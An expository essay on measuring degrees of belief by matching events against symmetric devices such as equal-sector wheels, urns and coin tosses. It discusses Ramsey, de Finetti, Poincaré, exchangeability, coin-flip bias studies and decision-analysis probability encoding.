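# Measuring degrees of belief against wheels, urns and other symmetric devices

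## Degrees of belief and the problem of putting numbers on them

A person's degree of belief in something, also called a credence or a subjective probability, is how strongly the person believes it is true. Philosophers, statisticians and decision theorists usually write it as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means the person is certain it is false and 1 means the person is certain it is true. People rarely find such a number by looking inward. One old way to get one is to compare the event with a reference device whose basic outcomes the person judges equally likely, such as a wheel with equal sectors, an urn of identical balls or a series of coin tosses.

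A woman may be quite sure that rain tomorrow is more likely than a rail strike tomorrow and still have no number in mind for either. Suppose that, when pressed, she offers 0.3 for rain. The problem is to say what would make 0.3, rather than 0.4, the right description of her opinion. A weather service can't settle this, because the question is about her opinion and she may disagree with the forecast. Her comparison with the strike doesn't settle it either, since 0.3 and 0.4 both exceed whatever small number she might give the strike. In *Belief and degrees of belief*, Huber (2009) imagines someone called Sophia whose credence in a sunny day in Vienna tomorrow is .52. Most readers will grant that Sophia is more confident of some things than of others, but it is much harder to say what about her makes .52 correct and .51 a mistake.

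An event, in this literature, is anything that will turn out true or false: rain tomorrow, a strike, a particular runner winning a race. A comparative judgement is a judgement that one event is more likely than another, less likely, or exactly as likely, with no number attached. People need only comparative judgements for most of the day. The British statistician Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, argues for numbers on the grounds that real problems usually contain several uncertainties at once, and that we measure them in order to combine them. He mentions a politician who preferred adverbs to numbers, and remarks that adverbs are difficult to combine. Lindley's textbook *Understanding Uncertainty* responds to the complaint that a number oversimplifies by likening a credence to a critic's score out of 100 for a wine, which misses many nuances but helps in comparing bottles.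 The analogy gives Lindley less support than he needs, because a wine score only has to rank the bottles, whereas he wants numbers he can add.

The rules for adding them are part of the probability axioms. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, gives three:

- No event has a probability below 0.
- An event that is certain to happen has probability 1.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

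The last rule is additivity. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti illustrated it with a contest in which two of the competitors are Italian, in a paper available in Spanish (de Finetti (1931), in *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*). In a simplified version with three runners, A, B and C, exactly one of whom will win, A and B are the Italians. Someone with credence 0.45 in A and 0.35 in B should have credence 0.80 in an Italian victory, which leaves 0.20 for C. De Finetti thought that people also reason this way without numbers. For example, a police inspector who gives some credence to the guilt of each of three suspects combines those credences to judge how likely it is that the inquiry is on the right track.

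### The scale problem

Suppose all we know of a person's opinion about the race is how she ranks the events by likelihood. A set of probabilities fits her ranking if it gives one event a higher number than another exactly when she finds it more likely, and the same number exactly when she finds the two equally likely. The scale problem is to say what fact about the person makes one set of probabilities correct and the others wrong when more than one fits her ranking.

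The problem arises even in a race with three runners, which has eight events, counting the impossible one and the certain one. Here are two sets of probabilities for those events.

| Event | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wins | 0 | 0 |
| C wins | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B wins | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A wins | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B or C wins | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A or C wins | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A or B wins | 0.80 | 0.75 |
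| Someone wins | 1 | 1 |

Both columns obey the axioms and rise from top to bottom without a tie, so they rank all eight events identically. We therefore can't use comparative judgements about the race to determine which column describes the person. Other assignments fit the ranking too. It requires only that A is likelier than B, B is likelier than C, C is not impossible, and "B or C" is likelier than A. Those conditions allow C any probability above 0 and below one third. Adding more events won't necessarily settle the probabilities either. Elliott points out that one can build larger examples in which fixing the probabilities of any given number of events still leaves others open.

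Elliott uses a pair of bets to argue that the two columns differ in more than notation, unlike 20°C and 68°F, which are the same temperature on different scales. One bet pays $1 if some event happens and the other pays $2 if it doesn't. Someone who goes by expected winnings should take the $1 bet only if her credence in the event is above two thirds, so finding the event more likely than not isn't enough to decide between them. Likewise, suppose she can choose in the race between a ticket that pays $1 if A wins and one that pays $2 if C wins. On the first set of probabilities, she should take the A ticket, which is worth 45 cents to the C ticket's 40. On the second set, she should take the C ticket, which is worth 50 cents to the A ticket's 40.

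So anyone who accepts the usual theory of rational choice must hold that the columns describe different opinions. A sceptic could reject that theory and keep only the ranking, and Elliott concedes that the argument is not conclusive. But the sceptic would lose a lot by doing so. Theories of evidence also depend on information that the ranking leaves out, because two events can be probabilistically independent under one set of numbers and dependent under another that ranks everything the same way.

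The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey saw the difficulty in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", in a passage quoted by Suppes (2006) in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*. Ramsey found three numbers easy to explain: 1 for full belief, 0 for full belief in the opposite, and 1/2 for believing a proposition and its opposite equally. He found it hard to explain what it means for a belief to be two thirds of the way to certainty, or for one belief to be twice as strong as another. In the case of 1/2, a comparative judgement does produce a number. Either it rains or it doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and someone who finds them equally likely must give each a probability of 1/2.

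Ramsey thought the strength of a feeling could not provide the other numbers, because the beliefs we hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives the example of eating a slice of bread in the firm belief that it will nourish and not poison him, but without any sense of conviction. Ramsey also objected that the natural unit for a feeling is the smallest difference a person can notice, and he saw no reason to expect as many noticeable steps between 1/3 and 1/2 as between 2/3 and 5/6. Suppes considers this dismissal too quick, since Norbert Wiener had published a careful mathematical theory of such thresholds in 1921, and he may be right. But a scale of feelings would still need some reason why the feeling attached to "A or B" should equal the sum of the feelings attached to A and to B, and thresholds alone don't provide one.

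### How length gets its numbers

Lindley writes, "All measurement is based on a comparison with a standard." Elliott works through the familiar case of length in detail. The relation "at least as long as", which anyone can check by holding two rods side by side, is enough to put a heap of rods in order. Any numbers that increase along the order will do, such as 1, 2, 3 or 5, 80, 81. We then add a way of joining rods, by laying them end to end, and require the number for the joined rod to be the sum of the numbers for its parts. Finally, we choose one length as the unit and call it 1, which fixes the number for every other length. A rod exactly as long as seven unit rods in a row gets 7, and a rod gets 1/7 if seven copies of it are exactly as long as one unit rod.

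Probability seems to have both ingredients already, since the numbers of exclusive events add when the events are joined by "or", and the certain event has the number 1. These rules still don't settle the probabilities in the race, because no two of its events are equally likely. A carpenter can cut equal copies of a rod and count how many fit along a plank, but the race has no equal pieces to count.

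A wheel supplies the copies. Let it have ten sectors, and let the woman from the opening example judge that the pointer is as likely to stop in any one of them as in any other. The sectors exclude one another and together make up a certainty, so by additivity each has probability 1/10 and any three of them have 3/10. The single sector serves as the unit, and additivity does the work of laying rods end to end. If she judges rain tomorrow exactly as likely as the pointer stopping in one of three chosen sectors, her credence in rain is 0.3. The figure 0.4 is wrong for her because she finds rain less likely than four sectors. (Whether the scale has to run from 0 to 1 is a separate question, about convention.)

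The drawback of this answer is that it adds sectors of a wheel to the things she has opinions about, such as rain and strikes, and assumes that she can compare the two kinds. Elliott warns that, in results of this type generally, a proof that the numbers are unique may mostly reflect how much structure its author assumed. This raises the question of whether she had a credence of 0.3 before anyone showed her a wheel. Lindley replies that people who have no idea how to measure the distance to the moon still believe that there is such a distance. He requires only that a person would wish to make the comparison if she knew how, not that she can always make it.

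The moon is a helpful comparison up to a point. We trust that it has a distance from us because the same notion of distance works so well for rods and roads, and it isn't obvious that we should trust degrees of belief in the same way. Elliott responds by separating two tasks that are both called measurement: explaining what the numbers stand for, and finding the numbers for a particular person. For the first task, Elliott thinks the numbers are justified if the theories of belief and choice that use them are good, whether or not anyone can infer the numbers from behaviour. The wheel is unusual because its advocates want to use it for both tasks.

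Comparing an event with a wheel can be called calibration, in the sense that engineers calibrate an instrument by checking it against a known standard. But it is clearer to call the procedure matching, because forecasters already use "calibration" for the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which she gives 0.3. Matching compares two opinions that the same person holds at the same moment, so it doesn't depend on how often it rains. If someone matches carefully and arrives at 0.3 for rain every day for a year, 0.3 is a correct measurement of what she believed even if it rains on two hundred of those days.

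### A short history

People worked with equally likely cases long before they thought of using them to measure belief. De Finetti (1933) recalls in *On the Probability Concept* that the definition of probability long applied only to artificial problems in which symmetry yields a finite number of equally probable cases, and the probability is the share of those cases that are favourable. This section is about extending probability from such problems to events such as rain and strikes.

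In a 1924 review of John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed comparing a bet on rain with a bet on the throw of a die. *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey* (Galavotti, 1991) credits the review with anticipating the definition of probability as degree of belief. Borel rejected Keynes's view that probability cannot be measured, and *Émile Borel Versus John Maynard Keynes* (Sakai, 2021) traces their disagreement through Borel's later work. Ramsey's essay, published posthumously in 1931, measured belief through a person's preferences, and *Ramsey's representation theorem* (Bradley, 2004) shows that its central proof applies Otto Hölder's theory of measurement. De Finetti reached similar ideas independently, by April 1928 by his own account. His 1931 paper defines credence by the price a person would set on a bet,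 but adds that one can begin with purely qualitative comparisons and show afterwards that numbers express them. In 1940 the American mathematician Bernard Koopman published axioms for comparative judgements and used sets of equally likely, mutually exclusive events as a scale for all other events. The American statistician Leonard Savage built on de Finetti in 1954 and gave conditions under which a person's comparative judgements fit exactly one set of probabilities. In 2000 Lindley made the device itself central, proposing that if you find an event just as uncertain as drawing a red ball at random from an urn with R red balls among N, then its uncertainty, for you, is R/N.

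## How equal sectors and additivity give a wheel its numbers

The reasoning about the ten-sector wheel works for any number of sectors, n. It assumes that the person's credences obey the probability axioms and that she accepts three things about the wheel:

- The pointer can't stop in two sectors at once.
- It must stop in one of them.
- Each sector is exactly as likely as any other.

The n sectors then all get the same probability, p. By additivity, their total probability is np. The pointer is certain to stop in one of them, so np = 1 and p = 1/n. Any k of the sectors together have probability k/n.

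On a wheel with 20 equal sectors, each sector has probability 1/20, or 0.05. Any seven sectors together have probability 0.35, whether they lie side by side or scattered around the rim, and the other thirteen have 0.65. The probabilities go up in steps of 0.05. More sectors would give finer steps, but a wheel with a thousand sectors is hard to build and read.

Coin tosses give fine steps in probability more easily. Ten tosses can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of heads and tails, and exactly one of them will occur. If the person finds all the sequences equally likely, each has probability 1/1,024, a little under 0.001. Exactly five heads turn up in 252 of the sequences, so that event has probability 252/1,024, or about 0.246. No set of sequences has a probability of exactly 0.3, but a set of 307 has a probability just below 0.3 and a set of 308 has one just above it.

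Finding all the sequences equally likely takes more than finding heads as likely as tails on each toss. Suppose she thinks the coin has either two heads or two tails, and has no idea which. Heads is then as likely as tails on every toss, yet she regards 1,022 of the 1,024 sequences as impossible. Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability*, work through the algebra for draws from two urns, and it carries over to two tosses. Write HT for heads followed by tails, and so on. If each toss is even, then

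P(HH) + P(HT) = P(TH) + P(TT)

P(HH) + P(TH) = P(HT) + P(TT)

Adding the two equations gives P(HH) = P(TT), so P(HT) = P(TH). But HH need not be as likely as HT. For example, probabilities of 0.4 each for HH and TT and 0.1 each for HT and TH satisfy both equations. So anyone who uses tosses as a reference device needs a judgement about whole sequences.

### Equal likelihood before there are numbers

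The derivation would be useless for measurement if "exactly as likely" just meant "has the same probability". One way to explain the phrase without numbers is by which sector the person would prefer a prize to be on. Suppose sector 4 carries a case of wine, sector 11 carries nothing, and she is offered a swap. If she doesn't care which sector carries the wine, she finds the two equally likely.

In *Event Exchangeability*, the economists Chew and Sagi (2005) trace this idea to Ramsey and de Finetti and define it precisely. Two events that can't both happen are exchangeable for a person if she is indifferent to swapping the prizes attached to them, whatever those prizes are and whatever the remaining events pay.

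The requirement about "any two prizes" keeps a person's likes and dislikes from being mistaken for beliefs about likelihood. Someone fond of the number 7 might enjoy winning on sector 7 for its own sake, and so be indifferent between a small prize there and the same prize on a sector she thought slightly more likely. But if that extra pleasure is a fixed amount, it can't exactly offset the difference in likelihood for both small and large prizes, so she will stop being indifferent when the size of the prize changes.

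Swaps also show that only the number of winning sectors matters. Suppose she wins the wine on sector 1 or 2. She doesn't mind if the prize on 1 moves to 3, or if the prize on 2 then moves to 4, so she is as happy with the wine on "3 or 4" as on "1 or 2". She can make this comparison without assigning numerical probabilities.

It is tempting to test neighbouring sectors only and let the equality pass around the wheel. Chew and Sagi give an example in which this fails. Exactly one of four events A, B₁, B₂ and C will happen, and they pay x, y₁, y₂ and z. A person values the whole arrangement at

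x + z + (y₁ + y₂)/2 + x(y₁ − y₂)/4

She is indifferent to swapping the prize on A with a prize on "B₁ or B₂", and likewise for C, but A and C are not exchangeable. When B₁ pays 1 and B₂ pays nothing, she values the whole bet at 1.75 if A also pays 1, but at only 1.5 if C pays 1 instead. So either she must consider every pair of sectors, which makes 190 pairs on a wheel of 20, or her preferences must satisfy conditions that rule out such cases.

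Chew and Sagi prove that three conditions are enough:

- Of any two events that can't both happen, one contains a part exchangeable with the other.
- If two events are exchangeable, adding to one of them a further event that matters to her makes it more than a match for the other.
- No endless series of separate events, each exchangeable with the next, can matter to her.

Under these conditions, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities so that two events have equal probability if and only if they are exchangeable. One case the theorem allows is a finite number of equally likely smallest events, which is a wheel with equal sectors. The reference device depends on this case, though they call it "trivial" and mathematically it is. The conditions rule out cases like the three-runner race, in which no two events are exchangeable.

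The swap test shows only that a person's credences in two events are equal. If she is indifferent to swapping the prizes on an event and its opposite, each credence is 1/2 only if her credences are additive. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* reports an experiment that used the test to find people's probabilities, and points to possible failures of additivity.

### The charge of circularity

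In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré objected that the traditional definition of probability, as the share of possible cases that are favourable, is circular. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, of which 11 include a six, so the probability of at least one six is 11/36, or about 0.31. But if we ignore which die shows which number, there are 21 combinations, of which six include a six, so the probability is 6/21, or about 0.29. Poincaré pointed out that the definition gives no reason to use the 36 cases rather than the 21. We have to add that the cases must be equally probable, and then "we are compelled to define the probable by the probable".

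This is a good objection to a definition, but the wheel's advocates are measuring one person's opinion, and they start from a comparison she can make without numbers.

The swap test also shows that most people don't regard the 21 combinations of two dice as equally likely. They would rather have a prize on "a four and a six" than on "two sixes", because a four and a six can come up in two ways. Someone who was indifferent among all 21 would have a credence of 6/21 in at least one six. She would probably lose money, but 6/21 would still be the correct description of her belief.

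Poincaré anticipated part of this reply. He allowed that we may stipulate which cases are equal, but insisted that we must justify the stipulation once we apply the result. He also distinguished the advice he might give a gambler about a single play, which he called subjective probability, from what an observer finds after recording a long run of play. The swap test concerns only the gambler's opinion, so it can't explain why red and black come up about equally often in the observer's notes.

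### Symmetry, frequency and ignorance

A person may judge the sectors equally likely for quite different reasons. She may have inspected the wheel and found the sectors equal in size and the hub well centred. She may have seen every sector come up about equally often over thousands of spins. Or she may know nothing that favours one sector over another.

A wheel with perfectly equal sectors can stand on a sloping table, so inspecting the sectors and observing the spins can lead to different probabilities. Even when inspection and observation lead to the same probability, the amount of evidence behind it can differ greatly. Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, compares a coin that merely looks symmetrical with one that looks symmetrical and has also landed heads about 500 times in 1,000 throws. The probability of heads is 1/2 in both cases. The cases differ in what Keynes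 called the weight of the evidence, which affects how easily new evidence will change the probability and which a reference device does not measure.

Pure ignorance is the most disputed of the three grounds. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that cases are equally possible when we are equally undecided about them. The rule that such cases should have equal probabilities is now called the principle of indifference. The trouble is that we can often divide the possibilities into such cases in more than one way. Franklin considers an urn that holds white, red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white seems to be 1/3 if the cases are white, red and blue, but 1/2 if they are white and not white.

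Always using the finest division doesn't save the principle, because we can divide red into scarlet and crimson, and then white gets 1/4. Quantities that vary continuously have no finest division. Franklin's example is a factory that makes metal squares of unknown size. Suppose we know only that the sides are at most 2 cm long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability of a side under 1 cm is 1/2. If all areas up to 4 square centimetres are equally likely, the same probability is 1/4.

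Franklin does not think such puzzles refute the principle. In his view, some ways of dividing the cases are more reasonable than others, and conflicts over complicated quantities give no reason to doubt that the six faces of a die have equal probabilities. He may well be right about the die, but a subjectivist, who takes probabilities to be one person's degrees of belief, can use a wheel without settling the matter. The derivation requires her to judge the sectors equally likely, and it works whatever her reasons for that judgement.

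The urn causes her no contradiction either, because she can't find the three colours equally likely and also find white as likely as not white. If she finds white and red exchangeable, and it matters to her whether blue carries a prize, then by Chew and Sagi's condition about adding an event, she must find "red or blue" more likely than white. She may hold either view or neither, and the swap test will show which. On this account, the subjectivist gives up any guarantee that two people will agree about the urn.

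### Why almost any belief about the push will do

People do agree about wheels, though, and Poincaré offered an explanation, now known as the method of arbitrary functions. A wheel has narrow sectors of equal width, alternately red and black. Someone pushes it, and how far it turns decides the colour. Poincaré shows that almost any smooth belief about how far it will turn gives red and black nearly equal chances.

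The proof in Poincaré's *Calcul des probabilités* (1912) uses a curve with the total turn of the wheel on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve above any stretch is the person's credence that the turn will fall in that stretch. This area is divided into vertical strips, each one sector wide and alternately red and black, so her credence in red is the total area of the red strips. Where the curve is smooth and the strips are narrow, neighbouring strips have almost the same height, so each red strip has nearly the same area as the black one beside it.

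Poincaré also puts a limit on the error. Let M be the steepest slope of the curve, A the furthest the wheel can turn and ε the width of a sector. The height varies by at most 2Mε within a pair of neighbouring strips, so the areas of the two strips differ by at most 2Mε². There are A/(2ε) such pairs, so the total red area differs from the total black area by at most MAε, which shrinks towards zero as the sectors get narrower.

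Suppose, for example, that the person thinks the wheel will make between 5½ and 14½ turns, most likely about 10. Her curve rises in a straight line from 5½ to 10, then falls in a straight line to 14½. The area under the curve is 1, so the peak has height 2/9 and the slope is 4/81, about 0.049. If the wheel can make at most 15 turns, Poincaré's formula gives these limits.

| Number of sectors | Largest possible gap between red and black | Range for each colour |
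|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.496 to 0.504 |

These are worst cases for a curve that steep. The actual gap in this example is zero with 20 sectors and a pointer that starts on the line between two of them, because the small surplus of one colour where the curve rises cancels the surplus of the other where it falls.

In a reference device, each sector must be as likely as every other, which is a stronger requirement than equal chances for red and black. A belief about how far the wheel will turn can make the sectors almost equally likely if it spreads smoothly over several whole turns. Narrowing the sectors doesn't help, because any given sector still passes the pointer only once a turn. In the example, adding up the contributions from all the turns gives each of the 20 sectors a probability between 0.0494 and 0.0506. If the push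 were so feeble that she was sure the wheel would go less than half a turn, half the sectors would have no chance.

The argument needs more than ignorance or physics alone to produce probabilities. Poincaré writes that if we knew nothing about the curve, we could calculate nothing. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, identifies two assumptions. First, slightly faster pushes must carry the wheel on to the next sector, with red and black getting equal shares of any small range of speeds. Second, the person's belief about the speed must not vary too abruptly from one speed to the next, although it can be more jagged if the wheel has finer stripes. De Canson concludes that the belief about speeds must come from elsewhere, so the mechanics of the wheel can't by themselves make 1/2 the objectively correct credence.

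Others who want an account of physical chance have tried to fill the gap. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, starts from reasonable initial credences, whereas Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, argues that arbitrary functions are of little philosophical use. De Canson's criticism seems right, but it has little bearing on the wheel's use as a measuring device. The person using the wheel already has some belief about the push, and only that belief matters for measurement. Poincaré's argument explains why people who disagree about the push can still agree about the sectors, but nobody has a comparable argument for events like rail strikes.

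### When the device is biased

Real devices are never perfectly symmetrical. Schneier (2023), in *Gaining an Advantage in Roulette*, quotes a description of how a slightly tilted roulette wheel can develop a "drop zone", where the ball leaves the outer rim on almost every spin. The mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery argued in 2007 that a hand-tossed coin wobbles, so it spends more time in the air with its starting side up. They predicted that it would land on that side about 51 per cent of the time.

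Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested the prediction in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) with 350,757 flips. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin, mostly in runs of 100, and filmed themselves. They chose the starting side of each run at random, caught the coin in the hand and began each later flip with the side that had just landed facing up. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent. It landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0 per cent, and the kind of coin made almost no difference.

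The person flipping made more difference. Individual same-side rates ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent, though the highest came from only 2,800 flips. The bias also faded with practice, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that about 10,000 flips, or ten hours, might nearly eliminate it, though they can't rule out tiredness as the cause. The participants knew the hypothesis, so some of them could have influenced the results, but the recordings and the close fit with the prediction make that unlikely.

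A bias of less than one percentage point is nearly negligible for a single toss, but it matters more over ten. If each toss starts heads up and lands heads with probability 0.508, independently of the others, the probability of ten heads in a row is 0.00114 and that of ten tails is 0.00083. Ten heads is then about 38 per cent more likely than ten tails. Someone who knew this and still gave every sequence a probability of 1/1,024 would be using a scale that didn't fit her own beliefs.

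A bias she can't connect with any particular outcome does less harm. If she knows that a wheel has a drop zone but not where it is, she may still be indifferent about which sector carries the prize on the next spin. The wheel then works for a single comparison but not for a series of spins, because she would learn something about the second result from the first. Likewise, someone who can't see which side of a coin faces up can find heads and tails equally likely while accepting the result about coins. Bartoš and colleagues recommend hiding the starting side when much depends on a toss. A gambler who knew it would earn about $19, on average, over a thousand one-dollar bets.

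Relabelling achieves the same thing deliberately. Let the coin land on its starting side with probability s, and let the starting side be heads with probability q. If the way of choosing the starting side has no effect on the flip, the probability of heads is

1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)(s − 1/2)

Suppose a coin starts heads up with probability q and lands on the side it started on with probability s. If q is 1/2, heads has probability 1/2 however large the same-side bias is. If q and s are both slightly off 1/2, the errors multiply, so the probability of heads stays very close to 1/2. When both are 0.508, it is 0.5001. The same idea works for a wheel with 20 sectors. Suppose someone shuffles cards numbered 1 to 20 and lays one on each sector. If the person whose beliefs are being measured finds every arrangement equally likely, and the shuffle has no effect on the spin, each number has probability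 1/20 for her, wherever the wheel tends to stop.

Pairing the tosses, a trick often credited to the mathematician John von Neumann, removes a bias without a second source of chance. You toss the coin twice, starting heads up both times, and count heads-then-tails as one result and tails-then-heads as the other. If both tosses agree, you ignore the pair. With a 0.508 chance of heads on each toss, both results have probability 0.508 × 0.492, or about 0.25. They would also be equally likely under any other constant bias, as long as the tosses are independent. About half the pairs are ignored, so ten usable results take about forty tosses.

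Both tosses of a pair must start with the same side up. In the coin study, each flip instead started with the same side up as the previous flip had landed. If the first toss starts heads up under that rule, heads-then-tails still has probability 0.508 × 0.492, but tails-then-heads has probability 0.492 × 0.492, because the coin has to change sides twice. Heads-then-tails therefore makes up 50.8 per cent of the usable pairs, so the pairing removes none of the bias.

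## Matching an event to the wheel by choosing between bets

In the 1970s, consultants at the Stanford Research Institute used a two-coloured wheel to put numbers on the opinions of executives and other experts. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein 1975) describes how they ran the interviews. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984) reprints an earlier version of the paper, with details of the wheel. It is a disk with two sectors, say one orange and one blue, and a fixed pointer, and the interviewer can make the orange sector larger or smaller. If the person thinks equal stretches of the rim are equally likely to stop at the pointer, her credence that orange will stop there equals the share of the rim that is orange.

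The procedure has four steps:

1. The interviewer and the person define the event so exactly that a clairvoyant could say whether it will happen without asking for clarification. "Wheat will be expensive in 1974" fails this test, because it leaves open the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange and the price.
2. The interviewer offers her a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays $100 if the event happens, and the other pays $100 if the pointer stops in orange.
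3. If she prefers to bet on the event, the interviewer makes the orange sector larger. If she prefers the wheel, the interviewer makes it smaller.
4. When she no longer minds which bet she gets, the interviewer reads off the orange share.

That share is her matching probability for the event.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman wonders whether the city council will approve a new bridge this year. The wheel has 100 equal sectors, and the interviewer chooses how many are orange. The interviewer can find the match efficiently by halving the remaining range with each question.

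| Question | Orange sectors | Bet she prefers | Range left for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Wheel | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 25 | Bridge | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 37 | Wheel | 25 to 37 |
| 4 | 31 | Bridge | 31 to 37 |
| 5 | 34 | Bridge | 34 to 37 |
| 6 | 35 | Bridge | 35 to 37 |
| 7 | 36 | Neither | 36 |

Her matching probability is 0.36. If she had still preferred the bridge at the seventh question, it would have been between 0.36 and 0.37. Seven questions are always enough to place an event within one of 100 sectors, because seven halvings can separate 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. A wheel with 1,000 sectors would take ten. She never has to think of a number, because she only chooses between two bets.

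The consultants were less mechanical about narrowing the range. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) recommend starting with an orange sector that is obviously too small, then trying one that is obviously too large. These first two choices are easy, so the person gets used to the task before the choices become difficult.

Most of their interviews were about quantities, such as next year's sales of a product. The interviewer picks a sales figure and matches the event that sales will be no higher. After repeating this for five to ten figures, in no particular order, the interviewer can draw a curve through the results. The manual advises against showing the points to the person being interviewed until the questions are finished, because she may try to make her later answers fit a smooth curve.

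The interviewer can also use the wheel to check the finished curve. In the manual's example, the curve gives a probability of 0.65 that sales won't exceed 1,400 units. The interviewer makes 65 per cent of the wheel orange and asks the interviewee whether she would rather bet on orange or on sales of no more than 1,400. If she finds it hard to choose, that point on the curve is probably right.

One could also keep the orange sector fixed and change the sales figure until the two bets match. Staël von Holstein and Matheson found this less effective because the person has to think about a new event at every question. The experiment in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* also slightly favoured keeping the event fixed.

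A wheel lets people see the share they are betting on, but the manual recommends it mainly for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, since people can't easily tell very thin sectors apart. For rarer events, it suggests comparisons with ten heads in a row or with a royal flush in poker, which it puts at roughly 1 in 65,000. That figure is about ten times too high, since the probability of a royal flush in a five-card deal is 1 in 649,740.

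The interviewer can also skip the bets and ask her which is more likely, that the council will approve the bridge or that the pointer will stop in orange, adjusting the sector until she finds them equally likely. The manual puts this verbal version first and suggests bets as a way of rephrasing the question when that helps. The verbal version avoids all the difficulties with prizes discussed below, but she has nothing to lose by answering carelessly, and the interviewer has to trust that she means the same thing by "more likely" for the council as for the wheel.

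### Why both bets have the same prize

Let a be the value she places on ending up with the $100, and b the value she places on ending up without it. Her credence in the event is p, and the orange share is s. If she goes by expected value, the two bets are worth

Event: pa + (1 − p)b

Wheel: sa + (1 − s)b

The difference between them is (p − s)(a − b). As long as she wants the prize, a − b is positive, so she prefers the bet on the event when p is greater than s, prefers the bet on the wheel when s is greater than p, and is indifferent only when p equals s. The interviewer doesn't need to know how much she wants the $100, and the prize doesn't have to be money.

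Both bets must offer the same prize in every respect that matters to her, including when she gets it. Suppose the wheel pays today and the bridge bet pays in December, and she values $100 in December only 90 per cent as much as $100 now. She will then match the bridge bet to a share of 0.324, although her credence is 0.36. Paying both prizes in December removes this error.

De Finetti measured a person's credence by the price she would set on a bet, but that price also depends on how she values money. Suppose the value of a sum to her is its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 units. She then values a second $50 less than the first, which makes her risk-averse. If her credence that the council will approve the bridge is 0.36, a bet that pays $100 if it does is worth 0.36 × 10, or 3.6 units, to her. The sum of money worth 3.6 units is 3.6², or $12.96, so that is the lowest price at which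 she would sell the bet. Anyone who divided this price by the $100 prize would conclude that her credence was 0.13.

The prices also make her look inconsistent. Her credence that the council won't approve the bridge is 0.64, so she would sell the opposite bet for 6.4², or $40.96. Credences inferred from the two prices would be 0.13 and 0.41, which add up to only 0.54, while the wheel gives 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1.

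The traditional remedy is to use small bets. This works if she takes the square root of her total wealth rather than of her winnings alone. With $10,000 in savings, she would sell the $100 bet for $35.94, which is very close to the right answer. But if she considers each bet on its own, she will sell a $1 bet for 13 cents, which is proportionally just as distorted as her price for a $100 bet. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) point out in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* that people in laboratory experiments act as if they were risk-averse even when the sums are fairly small. This makes it hard to justify reading credences directly from prices.

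### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's solution was to measure the value of the prizes first. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, sets out the method in modern terms. One finds three outcomes, the best, a middle one and the worst, such that the person is indifferent between having the middle one for certain and having a bet that gives her the best if the event happens and the worst if it doesn't. Her credence is then

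(value of middle − value of worst) / (value of best − value of worst)

For the woman with square-root values, the three outcomes are $100, $12.96 and nothing. The formula gives (3.6 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 0.36. So one can work out the right probability from her selling price, but only by knowing how she values money.

Ramsey finds these values using an event that she considers as likely as not. Suppose she is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The value of $25 is then halfway between the values of nothing and $100. If she is also indifferent between $6.25 and an even chance of $25 or nothing, the value of $6.25 is a quarter of the way from nothing to $100. If she is indifferent between $14.06 and an even chance of $6.25 or $25, the value of $14.06 is three eighths of the way. Since $12.96 lies between $6.25 and $14.06, her credence in the bridge must lie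 between 1/4 and 3/8, and further questions will narrow the range.

Ramsey's even-chance event is in effect a wheel with two equal sectors. He uses it repeatedly to divide the difference in value between two prizes into halves, quarters and eighths, whereas Spetzler and Staël von Holstein keep the prizes fixed and divide the wheel. Dividing the wheel is much easier, because Ramsey's method requires the person to have preferences about every intermediate prize.

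Neth objects that someone could have credences without valuing outcomes as finely as Ramsey's method requires. He imagines a person who distinguishes only between good and bad outcomes. Ramsey's method can measure her credences only in special cases, because it needs an outcome that she ranks between the good and the bad. Matching an event to a wheel requires only one good outcome and one bad one.

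Neth's other objection is that Ramsey assumes people maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose whatever has the highest average value when each outcome is weighted by its probability. In an example from the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No assignment of values to these sums makes both preferences maximise expected utility. It would be strange to conclude that these people have no degrees of belief, especially as they seem to use probabilities when they choose.

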